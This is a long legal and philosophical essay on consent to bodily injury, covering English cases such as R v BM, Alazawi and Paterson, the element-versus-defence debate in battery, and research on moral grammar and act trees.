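The Court of Appeal's *R v BM* (2018) concerned a Wolverhampton tattooist who had added "body modification" to his services. Without anaesthetic, he removed one customer's ear and another's nipple, and split a third customer's tongue to look like a reptile's. Prosecutors accepted that the customers had consented, or at least that they could not prove otherwise. In *Alazawi v Rex* (2026), the Court of Appeal added that the customers had received full information and suffered no complications. A plastic surgeon who saw photographs of the first customer thought the ear had come off "quite well", though the stitching was below a surgeon's standard.

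Before his trial, the tattooist appealed against a judge's ruling that consent could not be a defence. He argued that body modification was a natural extension of tattooing and piercing, and that his customers were entitled to decide what happened to their own bodies. The appeal judges disagreed, saying he had carried out a series of medical procedures for no medical reason and without being qualified. With no defence left, he later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to three years and four months in prison.

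Much of the 2018 judgment is about what a surgeon's qualification adds to technical skill. A cosmetic surgeon in the United Kingdom must be on a specialist register, and would meet the patient at least twice and explain the risks. The patient then has a two-week cooling-off period. A good surgeon also watches for signs of body dysmorphic disorder, a mental illness that can make people desperate to change their appearance, and may refer the patient to a psychiatrist. The customer whose ear was removed signed a consent form that described the tattooist as a "qualified modification artist", and the judges saw no form for the other two customers. The tattooist's clean premises and neat cutting were therefore irrelevant, because the protections that come with the surgeon's role were missing.

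The argument from personal autonomy failed too. The customer who lost an ear could have cut it off himself without committing an offence, but his consent could not make it lawful for somebody else to do it. Foster, writing on an Oxford ethics blog, contrasts this with the rule that a competent patient may reject a doctor's advice for irrational reasons or for none. An adult's refusal usually makes an operation unlawful, but consent does not always make one lawful.

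The judges in *BM* largely conceded that no principle lies behind the list of accepted activities, which lets a stranger pierce someone's tongue but not split it. They called the exceptions "at best ad hoc" and a reflection of what judges at different times had thought society valued, but suggested that almost all of them either bring some social benefit, as sport does, or would seem unreasonable to criminalise when everyone involved agrees. The second feature comes close to restating the question of which activities consent should make lawful. Mustill had already decided that nobody could satisfactorily explain why professional boxing is lawful, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, suspected that ear-piercing was lawful only because nobody would ever suggest otherwise.

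The judges' better reply was that a criminal trial is a poor place to investigate whether society ought to allow a new kind of injury. They concluded that courts should add to the list only activities closely analogous to those already on it, and leave the rest to Parliament. That is a sensible division of labour, but it makes the list no more principled. People still have to look up whether an activity is on it, because they cannot work this out from the purpose of the rule.

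Analogies have also proved unreliable. In *R v Wilson* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had branded his initials on his wife with a hot knife at her request, seeing no logical difference between this and a tattoo. In *Martin Hobday v R* (2025), a man had used an unsterile craft knife to finish cutting his initial into the skin of a 17-year-old, who had begun it and asked him to complete it. The prosecution accepted that her consent was legally valid, but the same court upheld his conviction. It said that *Wilson* was hard to justify and held that, outside medical treatment, there was no good reason to let people cut the skin of the young and vulnerable.

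The 2025 judges noted that even where consent is not a defence, it may be a reason not to prosecute, and that it is very relevant to the sentence, especially when the harm is not really serious.

### A lawful operation, unlawfully done

Mohammad Alazawi had no medical qualifications. He had been a healthcare assistant for an NHS trust and, by his own account, had helped first his father and later a doctor perform circumcisions. From about 2017 he ran his own service, mainly for Muslim families, visiting their homes and charging around £100. He injected a local anaesthetic, waited for it to work, fitted a plastic ring and cut away the foreskin. Police gathered evidence of 541 procedures.

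In England someone with no medical training may lawfully circumcise a boy for religious reasons if the parents consent, and Parliament has set no standards for how to do it. But the law restricts who may inject the anaesthetic. Alazawi pleaded guilty to twenty offences of injecting or supplying medicines. After a nine-week trial in 2025, a jury also convicted him of six frauds, seven counts of wounding with intent and one assault, among other offences.

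Since an unqualified person may lawfully make this kind of wound, prosecutors had to show why these particular wounds were crimes. They gave the jury two ways to reach a guilty verdict, which the trial judge called Route one and Route two.

Under route one, the jury had to be sure that Alazawi had defrauded the parents, and that they had agreed to the circumcision "wholly or in part" because he had assured them he was a doctor. If so, their consent was invalid and the wounding unlawful. Alazawi denied ever calling himself a doctor or surgeon, and said the flyers described him as a surgeon because of the printer's mistake.

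A role can therefore matter even when no rule requires it. The parents consented to these circumcisions only if a doctor performed them, although the law did not require a doctor.

If the jury was not sure about Route one, it considered Route two, which did not depend on any lie. The jury had to decide whether Alazawi had worked so unsafely that he exposed the child to "a significant and unnecessary risk of additional harm". Prosecutors pointed to circumcisions on carpets and kitchen tables, unsterilised equipment, and teenage assistants who appeared to have no training and whose names he did not seem to know.

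On appeal, Alazawi's lawyers did not contest Route one. They argued that Route two should never have gone to the jury because, without any regulations, he could not have known what standard he had to meet. His barrister conceded, when pressed, that some circumcisions must be too unsafe to be lawful whatever the parents agree to, but said that it was for Parliament to decide which ones.

According to the Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal reduces sentence in Mohammad Alazawi v R circumcision fraud*, no court had previously examined how to judge a religious circumcision by someone unqualified. Lady Justice May, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment in July 2026, agreed that regulation would be preferable but refused to wait for it. She noted that nearly every other accepted activity has rules to compare the defendant's conduct with, such as the rules of rugby, hospital procedures or local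 regulations for tattoo parlours, but ritual circumcision has none. Without such rules, prosecutors had argued that unsafe methods changed the "nature and quality" of the act. When the judges asked what it had changed from and how much change was needed, the prosecution's barrister could only answer that this was for the jury.

The judges were troubled that the trial judge had given the jury no clear standard. He had told them not to hold Alazawi to a surgeon's standard, but the expert witnesses were a consultant surgeon and a consultant anaesthetist, so jurors had little else to compare him with. Neither side had called a circumciser without medical training, which the judges found hard to understand given how well established the practice is. They held that the jury should have considered whether Alazawi had departed so far from the methods of "a competent and careful non-medical circumciser"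 that he exposed the child to a significant and unnecessary risk of additional harm.

The standard therefore depends on the role that someone may lawfully occupy. Circumcising a boy on a kitchen table might fall far below the standard for surgeons but not below the standard for religious circumcisers. The judges said they might well have found the convictions unsafe if the case had depended only on matters like the kitchen table and the young assistants.

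The judges upheld the convictions because of the anaesthetic. A non-medical circumciser has no right to inject it, and doing so safely involves weighing the baby, taking a medical history and calculating the dose. The judges concluded that no competent and careful non-medical circumciser would have injected it, and that a jury that had been asked the right question "must have convicted".

This part of the reasoning is open to doubt. The judges had just criticised the trial for lacking evidence of what competent non-medical circumcisers do, yet they decided without such evidence what one would never do. The trial judge had also told the jury not to convict of wounding on the basis of the anaesthetic offences alone, though the appeal judges thought this could only have helped Alazawi. According to the prosecution's barrister, a non-medical circumciser either works in a clinic where a professional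 gives the anaesthetic or uses none at all. If that is right, an unqualified man may stay within the law if he cuts a baby without pain relief, but may be guilty of wounding if he gives the relief himself. The rule makes sense as a way to keep amateurs away from dangerous drugs, but it is an odd way to judge how well the child fared.

The judgment can also be reconciled with *BM*, where clean premises and neat work made no difference to guilt, if courts consider how well the defendant performed an activity only after finding that it is on the accepted list. Removing an ear for decoration is not on the list, so skill is no defence, while the lawfulness of a religious circumcision, which is on the list, depends on how it was done.

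### One procedure or two?

Alazawi's lawyers also argued that the injection was a separate act because it came several minutes before the cut. If so, the danger of the anaesthetic could not make the cutting unlawful, and the injection by itself could support only a lesser charge, because Alazawi had not intended serious harm by it. The trial judge compared the procedure to a stabbing, in which prosecutors charge several blows as one assault. The Court of Appeal agreed that separating the injection from the cut would be artificial, because both were part of a single procedure that began with the needle and ended with the removal of the foreskin.

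The appeal judges ruled against Alazawi on conviction but reduced his sentence from nine years to six. The trial judge had given him four years for the woundings, three and a half for the frauds and one and a half for the injections, to be served one after another. The appeal judges thought that this punished him more than once for the same conduct, because the fraud was a large part of the reason the consent was invalid, and the injections were part of the procedure that made up the wounding. They also worried that the trial judge had been thinking of all 541 circumcisions rather than the few that led to convictions.

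How much harm Alazawi did is less clear. The Crown Prosecution Service said in a press statement, *Fake medical practitioner jailed for causing harm during multiple male circumcision operations* (2025), that his operations had caused lasting harm. On appeal, his barrister argued that no child had suffered serious complications. The trial judge had accepted that most of the procedures went without complications, and treated the risk Alazawi had created "on a vast scale" as the main wrong.

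### Lies about qualifications

Because Alazawi's lawyers accepted Route one, the appeal judges did not have to decide exactly when a lie about qualifications makes consent invalid. Earlier decisions on this question are not all consistent.

Diane Richardson, a dentist, kept treating patients after the General Dental Council had suspended her. In *R v Richardson* (1998), the Court of Appeal quashed her convictions for assault. It held that deception cancels consent in criminal law only if it concerns the nature of the act or the identity of the person doing it, and that identity does not include qualifications. The patients knew who she was and received the treatment they had agreed to. The judges thought her conduct reprehensible and suggested that the patients might be able to sue her.

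Two years later the same court took a broader view. In *R v Tabassum* (2000), a man with no medical qualifications had told women he was gathering information about breast cancer for a computer program for doctors. Several let him examine their breasts, and later said they had agreed only because they thought he had medical training. The court upheld his convictions for indecent assault. In its view the women had consented to the nature of the act but not to its quality, because they had agreed to touching for a medical purpose and his purpose was not medical.

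*R v Melin* (2019) concerned a man who gave two women Botox injections that seriously harmed them. The prosecution said he had claimed to be medically qualified. The Court of Appeal accepted that such a lie can invalidate consent if being a doctor is part of who the patient takes the practitioner to be. This keeps the rule in *Richardson* that only deception about identity or the nature of the act invalidates consent, but extends "identity" to cover something very like a qualification.

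We can reconcile the cases by comparing what each practitioner lacked. Richardson had trained as a dentist and had lost only her permission to practise, whereas the men in the other two cases had never been doctors. If patients care about qualifications because they want a competent practitioner, her lie made less difference to what they received. But a regulator may suspend a dentist because it doubts that she is fit to treat people, and a patient might reasonably care more about that than about her qualifications.

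The harder problem is how much detail to include in the description of what the patient agreed to. Richardson's patients got what they agreed to if that was "a filling by Diane Richardson", but not if it was "a filling by a dentist who is allowed to practise". The drilling is the same under either description, so it can't show which is right. Under route one, the more generous approach applied to the parents, since it was enough that they had relied partly on the claim that Alazawi was a doctor. But if every lie of that kind cancelled consent, a competent surgeon might become a criminal for exaggerating how many operations he had done. The judges in *Alazawi* did not set a limit on which lies cancel consent, because nobody asked them to.

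### The surgeon who didn't need to operate

Ian Paterson was a qualified breast surgeon who worked in NHS and private hospitals in the English Midlands, and his patients had signed consent forms. But he operated on people who did not need surgery, after exaggerating or inventing their risk of cancer. In April 2017 a jury in Nottingham convicted him of 17 counts of wounding with intent and three of unlawful wounding, involving ten private patients. The judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal increased to 20 that August.

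The problem was the purpose, as when a surgeon knowingly removes a healthy appendix for the fee. Prosecutors suggested that Paterson might have wanted the money, though his motives remained unclear. He maintained that the operations were necessary.

There are two ways to explain why the operations were crimes. One is that his lies about cancer invalidated the patients' consent, much as Alazawi's claim to be a doctor invalidated the parents'. The other is that needless surgery is not proper medical treatment, so the medical exception would not cover it even if the consent forms had been valid. The second explanation could also apply when the surgeon has not lied. Suppose a surgeon truthfully tells a patient that a breast is healthy, but the patient, out of unfounded fear, asks him to remove it anyway for a large fee. No lie invalidates the consent, but it is doubtful that the operation is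 proper treatment.

Surgery can still be lawful if it doesn't cure a disease. Cosmetic surgeons operate on healthy people, and the judges in *BM* accepted that elective surgery can be reasonable when someone qualified performs it. They also thought it significant that no reputable surgeon would split a tongue for cosmetic reasons. What counts as a proper purpose seems to depend a good deal on what the medical profession is willing to do, which can change.

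Good intentions do not make an improper operation lawful, because purpose is only one of the conditions of the medical exception. Lord Mustill pointed out that a doctor who ends a patient's life to spare them agony is guilty of murder, even if the patient agreed. He thought that someone who causes serious harm out of a sincere belief in a pseudo-medical treatment also commits an offence.

Paterson's case also raised questions about standards, because he gave some patients who did have cancer a version of mastectomy that left behind breast tissue, where the disease could return. In October 2024 a coroner began inquests into the deaths of more than 60 of his former patients. An inquest establishes how someone died, but a coroner may not decide whether a named person is guilty of a crime.

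## Does consent change what is done, or only whether it is allowed?

Ian Paterson's operations were crimes, unlike an honest surgeon's, but lawyers disagree about how to describe what the honest surgeon does. On one view, lack of consent is part of the definition of battery, so cutting a patient who agreed was never a battery. On the other, every cut is a wrong on its face, and consent is a defence. A surgeon who clearly had consent avoids liability either way, but the two views can give different results when nobody can tell whether the patient agreed.

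### Element or defence?

Lack of consent is an *element* of battery if the person suing has to prove it along with the contact itself. Consent is an *affirmative defence* if the defendant has to prove it once the person suing has proved a harmful or offensive contact.

The first two American Restatements of Torts made lack of consent an element of the tort. Geisinger (2021) reports in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?* that a 2019 draft of the Restatement Third left the courts to decide who has to prove consent. The finished volume gives consent its own chapter, between the definitions of the torts and privileges such as self-defence, according to the American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026).

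Courts elsewhere are divided too. Canadian judges treat consent as a defence, English judges usually treat its absence as an element, and Australian judges have done both. Fewer than half of American courts have considered the question, and most of those treat the absence of consent as an element.

Geisinger thinks they chose it without considering it carefully. Many of them copied it from the early Restatements or from a well-known textbook, which quoted a remark by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes in an 1887 divorce case. The court had to decide whether a wife had deserted a husband who, she said, had agreed to her leaving. Holmes reasoned that a wife who leaves with her husband's consent has not deserted him, and added that lack of consent is likewise part of the definition of assault. He cited an English case from 1848 in which the judges gave only brief reasons. This history gives the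 view little support, though it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

### When the evidence is evenly balanced

Suppose a patient says she never agreed to an operation and the surgeon says she agreed out loud, with no form and no witness. In a civil case, whoever has the burden of proof must usually show that their account is more likely than not. If *p* is the probability, on all the evidence, that the patient consented, then:

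- if lack of consent is an element, the patient wins when *p* < ½
- if consent is a defence, the patient wins when *p* ≤ ½

The rules differ only when *p* is exactly one half, but a jury may well find the evidence evenly balanced when it has only one person's word against another's. The burden also decides who loses if neither side offers any evidence about consent.

Geisinger argues that the element view makes a person's body available to others until that person proves otherwise, while the defence view makes it unavailable until someone else proves permission. These are the two default rules, permitted unless refused and forbidden unless permitted. But this overstates the contrast, because a burden of proof applies when a court judges the act afterwards. Under either view, a surgeon has a duty not to cut a patient without consent or an emergency, though the element view makes it easier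 to get away with breaking that duty.

A better argument is based on who can most easily remove the doubt. Geisinger imagines the escape artist Harry Houdini walking through a park, looking ill, after having said that anyone may punch him in the stomach. Someone who wants to punch him can ask whether the offer still stands, whereas Houdini would have to warn every passer-by. Most people don't want to be punched, so it makes sense to put the burden on the person who intends the contact. On the other side, the Restatement's drafters noted that the person suing usually knows more about whether they were willing.

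Geisinger also argues that consent often leaves the wrong in place. If a healthy person asks a surgeon to cut them and truly wants the pain, the cut still hurts. On this account, the patient has only permitted a wrong by giving up the right to complain about it. The example shows that consent does not remove the harm, but defenders of the element view do not claim that it does. They say that harming someone who agreed to it does not wrong them.

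The defence view is more convincing when the patient only seemed to agree. In an 1891 Massachusetts case, a ship's passenger held out her arm for a vaccination and later said she had not consented. Her assault claim failed because she had given apparent consent, meaning conduct that a reasonable observer would take for consent, whether or not the person inwardly agreed. If she was telling the truth, there was no consent to change what kind of act the injection was, and the rule only protected a doctor who made a reasonable mistake.

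Kenneth Simons, who led the drafting of the new Restatement, distinguishes actual consent from apparent consent. In an abstract published by LexBlog (2026), he writes that actual consent "vitiates the wrong", and he treats apparent consent as a separate and sufficient reason to deny liability. So the element view could be right about actual consent and the defence view about apparent consent. Geisinger objects on practical grounds that the same evidence often bears on both kinds of consent, and that jurors would struggle if the burden of proof fell on one party for what the patient wanted and on the other for what the surgeon reasonably believed.

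### Moral magic

Moral philosophers have a similar disagreement. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) finds it striking that autonomous people can create and remove one another's rights and obligations by an act of will. On this view, the patient's consent removes the surgeon's moral duty not to cut, as it removes the legal duty in Hohfeld's analysis, and a cut that would have been wrong becomes permissible. The blog post *Magic* (2019) reproduces her best-known examples, in which consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

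Hurd adds that consent sometimes makes an act permissible without making it right, which she calls a "stained permission". Her example is a doctor who performs repeated abortions for a woman who prefers them to birth control. Hurd argues that people who support abortion rights may think the woman chooses badly and still accept that she is entitled to choose and that the doctor may act on her choice. Here consent changes only whether the act is allowed, and the same might be true when a surgeon performs a cosmetic operation that he expects the patient to regret.

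Hurd and the legal philosopher Larry Alexander both think consent is a state of mind. Hurd thinks a consenting patient intends the surgeon's act, while Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, says the patient waives an objection to it. Alexander's view fits ordinary patients better, because someone who dreads an operation and would be relieved if it were cancelled can still consent to it.

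On both accounts, words and signatures are only evidence of consent. If a patient had silently decided to agree to an operation, a surgeon who performed it without asking would not wrong the patient. The surgeon would still be to blame for going ahead without any reason to think the patient agreed. Hurd suggests that someone like this is guilty of an attempted crime at most.

### An argument that consent changes nothing

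Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, also thinks that consent is a state of mind but denies that it can make a wrong act permissible. His example is a large facial tattoo that is expensive, painful, ugly and permanent, and that the customer will enjoy only briefly. The customer knows all this and agrees. Hurtig argues:

1. Consent could make an act permissible only if the balance of reasons was against the act beforehand.
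2. Someone who agrees to such an act either knows that the balance is against it or does not.
3. If they don't know, they lack relevant knowledge, so their consent is invalid.
4. If they know and agree anyway, they are irrational and so not competent, and their consent is again invalid.
5. Consent is therefore invalid in exactly the cases where it would have had something to change.

If a patient's appendix is inflamed, the reasons already favour operating, so consent makes no difference. A patient who agrees to have a healthy appendix removed must be either misinformed or irrational, because the reasons are against operating.

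The fourth step sets too high a standard for consent. Courts require the ability to weigh the relevant facts, and a competent adult may use that ability badly. Hurtig replies that depression and serious intoxication undermine consent because they tend to make people irrational, so irrationality itself should undermine it too. But those conditions can take away a person's ability to weigh reasons, while someone who makes one foolish choice may still have it.

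Another problem with the argument is that the patient's not having agreed may be a reason for the surgeon not to cut, but it gives the patient no reason to refuse. So a patient can know that the surgeon must not cut yet, and rationally remove that reason by consenting.

Hurtig needs to show that a lack of consent is not itself a reason, and he tries to do so with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a lifesaving transfusion. He argues that if the patient has no reason to refuse, the refusal would have to create a reason out of nothing, and that if the patient does have a reason, such as that God has forbidden transfusions, that reason counts against the transfusion and the refusal adds nothing.

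The philosopher Manson's account of consent suggests a reply to Hurtig. On this account, consent operates against standing norms of the form "S may not do X, unless R consents". The doctor already has a duty under such a norm, so the patient does not have to create a reason by refusing. This also explains better why Dr. Shulman wronged Georgette Malette by ignoring her card. He did not need to find out whether God really forbids transfusions. Hurtig could still ask what justifies the norm. The obvious answer is that it is her body, but his list of reasons leaves this out.

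He concedes, however, that consent can change what is legally permitted, and that there is excellent reason to have institutions that require it, because people are selfish and misjudge one another's interests. A hospital that accepted his whole argument would still have good reason to ask patients before operating.

### The executioner of Paris

A role can also seem to turn one act into another. Louis XVI appointed Charles-Henri Sanson executioner of Paris, and during the Revolution Sanson executed the king and then members of each faction that lost power. In *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) imagines Sanson defending his career against a critic called Mercier.

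In Applbaum's debate, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”* summarises it, Sanson admits to killing, rather than saying that he only carried out sentences, and says that it was justified. But he claims that his role made it a different kind of act. Plenty of vengeful citizens were ready to kill Robespierre, he says, "but only I could execute him". He adds that if he carried out only the sentences he agreed with, he would be killing on his own judgement, like a hired assassin. Mercier answers that he is only asking Sanson to refuse sometimes when his role requires him to kill, not to kill anyone outside that role.

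Applbaum took up the general argument in *Are Lawyers Liars?* (1998) and *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000). The rules of a practice can create new kinds of act. Nobody could steal a base, for example, before baseball had rules. If executing someone or arguing a case in court is an act of this kind, perhaps only the rules of the practice can determine whether a person did it properly. It would then make no sense to ask how the role can permit something otherwise wrong, because nobody could do that thing outside the role.

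Applbaum replies that giving an action a new description does not make the old one false. An execution is still a killing, and a lawyer who deliberately gets a jury to believe something false may be a zealous advocate and also be lying. Professional rules against dishonesty don't settle whether the lawyer is lying, because they define dishonesty narrowly enough to exclude, for instance, many false statements about price in a negotiation.

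This doesn't prove that executions are wrong, since some killings may be justified. But Sanson has to justify his executions as killings, and he can't do that just by naming his office. Applbaum's test is whether one could give each person harmed a reason they would accept if they were reasonable.

"Operating" seems a more respectable description than "executing", but the old description is also still true here, because the surgeon is cutting someone. The surgeon can give the person he cuts a better justification, which is that they agreed to it and that it is for their own good. Sanson could tell a condemned man only that his death would help preserve public order. Even in an emergency, when the patient has not agreed, the surgeon can point to the benefit and to what the patient would probably have wanted.

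Calling the act "operating" does not strengthen this defence. Cornelius Williams was operating when he scraped Anna Mohr's left ear, and Paterson was operating when he removed healthy tissue, but neither man had permission.

### One act or several?

Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who moves a blade, cuts a patient and begins an operation performs three acts or one. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), described a man who moves his arm, works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people inside. She held that he performs a single action with four descriptions, and Donald Davidson took the same view of actions in general.

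In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman counted several acts where one is done by doing another, such as cutting the skin by moving a blade. One of his reasons was that the acts have different causal relations. Moving the blade causes the skin to part, but it would be odd to say that cutting the skin causes the skin to part. Davidson's defenders can reply that this sounds odd only because "cutting" already mentions the result, just as it would be odd to say that the cause of a fire caused the fire. Goldman's acts can be arranged in a diagram called an act tree, which psychologists have since borrowed.

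The dispute matters less for permission than one might expect. Nobody can permit the surgeon to begin the operation while forbidding the cut that begins it. If the operation and the cuts and movements it requires are separate acts, permission for the operation has to extend to the others, and if they are all one act, the patient's consent has to cover it under every description that matters. Williams's act was "an operation on an ear by Mohr's chosen surgeon", but it was also "an operation on the left ear", which Mohr had not agreed to. Neither theory determines which descriptions matter, so both need an account of the scope of consent. Both also leave open how to group successive movements, as the judges had to do when they treated Alazawi's injection and cut as one procedure.

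### Labels and permissions

Based on these views, a machine could represent a cut in two ways. It could give each act a single label, such as "surgery" or "battery", with consent built into its meaning, which fits the element view. Or it could keep a fixed description of the act and store the permission separately, which fits the defence view and Applbaum's argument.

| What happens | One label | Lasting description and separate permission |
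|---|---|---|
| The patient agrees | Surgery | Cut; permission granted |
| The patient refuses | Battery | Cut; permission refused |
| Nobody knows whether the patient agreed | No label is known to be correct | Cut; permission unknown |
| The patient withdraws consent halfway | Surgery, then battery | Cut; permission ends at a stated time |
| The surgeon operates on the wrong ear | Battery | Cut; permission covers only the other ear |

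Storing an act separately from whether it is allowed has a clear advantage when consent is unknown or changes. The machine can record that a surgeon is about to cut someone before it has established whether the surgeon is allowed to, and if consent is withdrawn, only one entry has to change. If the machine instead uses a single label and wrongly classifies an act as surgery, it may have no record that anyone was cut.

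However, if the separate entry is "unknown", a machine still needs a default rule to reach a decision. It needs that rule before anybody acts, whereas a court applies its burden of proof afterwards. The entry also does not record whether the operation is a good idea, so someone persuaded by Hurtig would want the reasons for and against it recorded as well.

A lasting description of an act need not call it a wrong. As Hurd's examples show, a host who welcomes guests to dinner has not excused a series of trespasses, and it would be strange to store a handshake as a battery with a defence attached. "Entered the house" and "touched the hand" are enough. For a cut, the description should also include the injury, because under English law consent alone is enough for a light touch but not for a wound.

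## How do people's minds represent acts that depend on consent?

Psychologists have to infer from people's judgements whether the mind gives an act a single label or stores the permission separately. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), the legal scholar John Mikhail argued that people judge acts by unconscious rules that resemble the law of battery and homicide. He modelled this "moral grammar" on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. English speakers know that "cat the sat" is wrong even if they can't state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people recognise many forbidden acts in the same way.

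### From a scene to a verdict

Much of the evidence comes from trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway train by doing something that kills one. In the Bystander case, a person throws a switch that diverts the train onto a side track, where it kills one man. In the Footbridge case, a person throws a man off a bridge into the train's path, and his body stops it. The slides for a talk, University of Pennsylvania Law School's *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), report an early experiment in which 40 people were far more willing to accept throwing the switch than throwing the man, and struggled to explain why. One called their reaction intuitive and "not logically justifiable".

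Mikhail's explanation is that people unconsciously turn each scene into a structured description and then apply rules to it. Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, sets out the steps:

1. Pick out the relevant descriptions of what the person does.
2. Put the events in order of time.
3. Work out which events cause which.
4. Mark some effects as good or bad, so that a death is bad and a rescue is good.
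5. Separate the person's goal from the side effects, presuming at first that the person meant the good effects and not the bad ones.
6. Identify any wrongs, such as battery, and work out whether the act is forbidden.

The first five steps produce an act tree. The main line runs from a bodily movement at the bottom, through the means, to the person's goal at the top, and side effects branch off it. In the Footbridge tree, touching the man, throwing him and making the train hit him are all batteries, and they are on the main line because they are how the five are saved. In the Bystander tree, making the train hit a man is also a battery, but it is on a side branch because the five would be just as safe if he were not there.

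The grammar as a whole has the default rule "permitted unless forbidden". Battery is one of the acts it forbids, so the definition of battery is important for consent.

### Two trees for one cut

The table gives simplified act trees for an appendix operation and a stabbing. In the main line, the person does each act by doing the one below it.

| Part of the tree | Operation | Stabbing |
|---|---|---|
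| Goal | Curing the patient | Injuring the victim |
| Means | Removing the appendix | |
| Means | Cutting the abdomen | Cutting the abdomen |
| Means | Moving the scalpel | Moving the knife |
| Bodily movement | Moving the hand | Moving the hand |
| Side effects | Soreness and a scar | Blood on the floor |
| Circumstance | The patient agreed to this operation | The victim did not agree |

The surgeon's cut is on the main line, like the throw in the Footbridge case, because the surgeon intends it as a means to a good result. If people condemned every harmful contact used as a means, they would have to condemn surgery.

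The good result can't explain the difference, because throwing a man off a bridge to save five people also has a good result. Nor is it enough that the cut helps the patient, because the operation would be forbidden if the patient had refused, even if the surgeon's movements, means and goal stayed the same. Only the last row of the table would change. An act tree that recorded causes and intentions but not circumstances would be identical for the permitted operation and the forbidden one.

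Mikhail has put consent in two different places. In the 2011 book, as Demont reports, battery is touching someone without their "express, implied or hypothetical consent". Under this definition the stabbing contains a battery and the operation does not. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, compares two versions of the definition for harmful battery, taken from the first and second Restatements of Torts:

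- **five elements:** voluntary act AND intention to cause harmful or offensive contact AND harmful contact AND no consent AND no privilege
- **three elements:** voluntary act AND intention to cause harmful or offensive contact AND harmful contact

A privilege is another legal justification, such as self-defence. In the three-element version, both the surgeon and the attacker commit a battery on the face of it, and the patient's consent is a defence. Lawyers dispute whether lack of consent is an element of battery, and the same question arises here about how people's minds represent battery. Mikhail prefers the three-element version as an account of the basic norm, though his reading of the second Restatement is open to question. Geisinger counted the Restatement among the texts that make lack of consent an element, and Mikhail concedes in a footnote that his own remarks simplify it.

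Mikhail's main reason for separating consent is psychological. An observer can notice that someone has deliberately caused a harmful contact just by following movements, goals and effects. Noticing that the contact was permitted may require working out what the other person wanted, agreed to and would have said if asked. Mikhail suggests that some other animals might share the first ability, while the second may be uniquely human. The published version of the paper, *Any Animal Whatever* (2014), defends the same division. This is a hypothesis, and the 2013 draft hardly engages with research on animals. The hypothesis predicts that people should detect the harm before they take account of the permission, which psychologists could test.

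Mikhail recognises three kinds of consent. A boxer gives express consent to being punched. The ship's passenger who held out her arm for a vaccination gave implied consent, which here means much the same as apparent consent. Hypothetical consent is the consent a reasonable person in someone's position would have given, and Mikhail uses it to explain why doctors may operate on an unconscious accident victim.

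He also tested hypothetical consent with a reversed Footbridge case, in which someone saves a man's life by throwing him out of the train's path, but injures him. Participants answered the same question as in the original case, whether it was permissible to throw the man, and the great majority said yes. This is good evidence that people do not judge the words "throw the man" by themselves, but weaker evidence that they imagined his consent, because they may only have noticed that the throw was good for him. A version in which the man had asked beforehand not to be rescued would help to separate consent from benefit, as Georgette Malette's card did for the Ontario judges.

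Express consent can be hard to judge too, because it is limited in scope. Mikhail points out that a nurse's or doctor's movements may be identical in a routine examination and in a sexual battery. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know what the patient agreed to and what the nurse or doctor had in mind, neither of which is visible.

### Do people really think in trees?

*The Mental Representation of Human Action* (Levine, Leslie and Mikhail, 2018) uses linguistic probes to test whether people represent acts this way. These probes are sentences whose acceptability depends on how someone understands an act. "The surgeon cured the patient by removing the appendix" sounds natural, but "the surgeon removed the appendix by curing the patient" does not, so removing the appendix must be lower in the tree. Probes with "in order to" pick out goals and means. In Mikhail's example, most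 people would balk at saying that the man in the Bystander case turned the train in order to kill the person on the side track, which suggests they treat the death as a side effect.

Levine and her colleagues ran six studies. In the first, they drew act trees for two classic moral dilemmas and predicted how people would respond to the probes. The data supported the trees but also included some results the trees had not predicted, which the researchers tried to explain in the next three studies. In the fifth, they applied the method to a less familiar case. In the sixth, they compared it with another way of measuring how people represent actions, and they argue that their method does better.

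These results support the idea that people organise acts into means, goals and side effects, but they don't show that people reach moral verdicts by applying rules to the resulting trees. *An investigation of the use of linguistic probes* (2016) tested the second claim using dilemmas about intended and foreseen harm. Participants' responses to "by" and "in order to" did not relate to their moral judgements in the way that moral grammar predicts. Both sets of findings could be right if people build something like an act tree but also use other information to decide what is permissible.

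Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, argues that other information does matter. People's moral judgements differ by gender, and they favour the young, relatives and members of their own group. A universal grammar built around battery and homicide does not explain these patterns. Martin concludes that either the grammar has the wrong rules or people do not use a grammar to make moral judgements.

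Defenders can reply with Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Fluent speakers make grammatical mistakes when they are tired, but linguists do not rewrite the grammar to include those mistakes. Similarly, a preference for one's own relatives might interfere with a person's moral knowledge without being part of it. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* makes this argument, and argues that moral psychologists who claim to study competence sometimes overlook the distinction. On this view, only considered judgements count as evidence, meaning those that people make in favourable conditions and without too much attention to their own interests.

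The reply is reasonable, but Demont objects that if the theorists choose which judgements reflect competence, and change their choice as the theory develops, the theory's predictions become trivially true. To avoid this, the defenders would need to say in advance which judgements they will discard. This is difficult for the patterns Martin describes, because many people who favour their own children in an emergency would still do so after careful thought.

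Demont also doubts that anyone could verify that a child has an innate grasp of touching without "express, implied or hypothetical consent". *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) reviews research on property which found that children as young as three assume that whoever allows or forbids the use of an object owns it. Children also object when someone tries to stop a child from playing with a toy that its owner has allowed him to use. So some understanding of permission appears early. That is compatible with innate rules, but children could also have learned it, since by the age of three they have had a good deal of practice with toys and with being told to ask first.

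### Patients who were lied to

Moral grammar relies on consent to distinguish surgery from battery, but it leaves largely open when an agreement counts as consent. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) surveyed Americans on this question and found that most lay people share philosophers' view that force and incapacity undermine consent, but not their view that fraud does.

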